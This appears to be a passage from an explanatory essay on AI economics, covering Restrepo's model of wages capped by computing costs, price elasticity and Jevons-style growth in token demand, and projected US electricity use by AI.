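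Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. Past data can't settle the disagreement, because no earlier machine could learn most human jobs. Shulman's reply is strong against bottlenecks in human skills but weaker against land, minerals and building permits, because more intelligence may help people use these better but can't simply replace them.

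### Wages tied to the cost of computing

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models what would happen to wages if computers could do every kind of work. In the model, replacing one unit of a worker's labour takes a finite amount of computing, though that amount may be very large for work that depends on a human touch.

He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as hospitality and the arts. The economy can't keep growing unless it does more bottleneck work, so computers eventually take part in all of it. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human, because the computing power would be more valuable elsewhere.

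An employer won't pay a person more than the cost of the computing that could replace them:

*highest wage* = *price of a unit of computing* × *units needed to replace the worker*

If one H100 can replace an accountant, its October 2026 rent of $2.74 an hour caps the accountant's pay. If it takes 20 H100s, the cap is about $55 an hour. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain does between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, about as much as 10 to 1,000 H100s at their peak 16-bit speed. The cap for a job that needed as much computing as a brain does would therefore be between $27 and $2,700 an hour. Many jobs need far less computing, and better software lowers the cap further.

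In the long run, wages in Restrepo's model stop falling. Computers can do all the essential work, so doubling the amount of computing doubles output, and each extra unit adds as much as the last. The price of computing in goods therefore settles at a fixed level, as does the wage. Output keeps growing with the amount of computing, and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. In Hanson's model, wages keep falling with computer prices because each extra machine adds less output than the last.

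Restrepo also proves that total wages would end up no lower than before AI. A group of workers could always produce things the old way on their own, so they wouldn't accept less. He acknowledges that this proof fails if the workers also need something in limited supply, such as land or energy, because AI companies could outbid them for it. He expects AI to increase the supply of such things.

In Restrepo's model economy, goods become cheaper relative to total income, but eventually stop becoming cheaper relative to wages. The hours of work needed to buy a table would stop falling, even as the owners of computers grew richer. This would reverse the long-standing pattern in which the price of computing fell more relative to wages than relative to other goods.

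That point may be far off. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ FLOP/s, based on an estimate for 2023. Using the lower of his figures for the brain, eight billion people together have 80,000 times that capacity. Labour's share could still fall much sooner if AI needs far less computation than a brain to do the same job.

### Cheaper computing can use more energy

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that England burned far more coal after James Watt introduced a more efficient steam engine, because steam power became cheap enough for industries that had never used it. Litowitz and colleagues argue that the same is happening with AI tokens.

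Whether total spending rises when the price falls depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε. If use is proportional to the price to the power −ε, total spending is proportional to the price to the power 1 − ε, so a lower price raises spending only if ε is greater than one. If the price halves and ε is 0.5, use rises by 41% and spending falls by 29%. If ε is 1.5, use rises by 183% and spending rises by 41%.

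Shulman estimates that the computer industry's revenue rises by a fifth of a doubling, or about 15%, whenever the amount of computing doubles. This implies a price elasticity of demand of about 1.25, so halving the price raises use about 2.4-fold and spending by 19%. That elasticity overstates how strongly people respond to price alone, because incomes grew and programmers invented new uses over the same decades.

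AI's total energy use can grow even when spending on AI falls. Suppose the price of an AI answer falls tenfold in a year, but the energy it needs falls only fourfold, because part of the price cut comes from competition and cheaper hardware. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.8, people ask for 6.3 times as many answers. They spend 37% less on AI, but AI uses 58% more energy. In this example, energy use rises whenever the elasticity is above about 0.6, because the number of answers then grows more than fourfold.

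Litowitz and colleagues claim that each tenfold fall in price expands the market more than tenfold, but they don't estimate an elasticity. By their estimate, the world used about a trillion tokens a day in mid-2024, and an analysis they cite put the number at 10 trillion to 100 trillion in 2025. Falling prices explain only part of this growth, because the models also got better and began to reason at length.

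AI used an estimated 53 to 76 terawatt-hours of electricity in the United States in 2024 and is projected to use 165 to 326 in 2028. Even the smallest increase these ranges allow would more than double AI's electricity use, despite rapid gains in efficiency. The upper figure for 2028 would be about 7% of all American electricity. Where power is already short, as on the PJM grid, such growth also raises costs for other producers, including those whose goods AI was expected to make cheaper.
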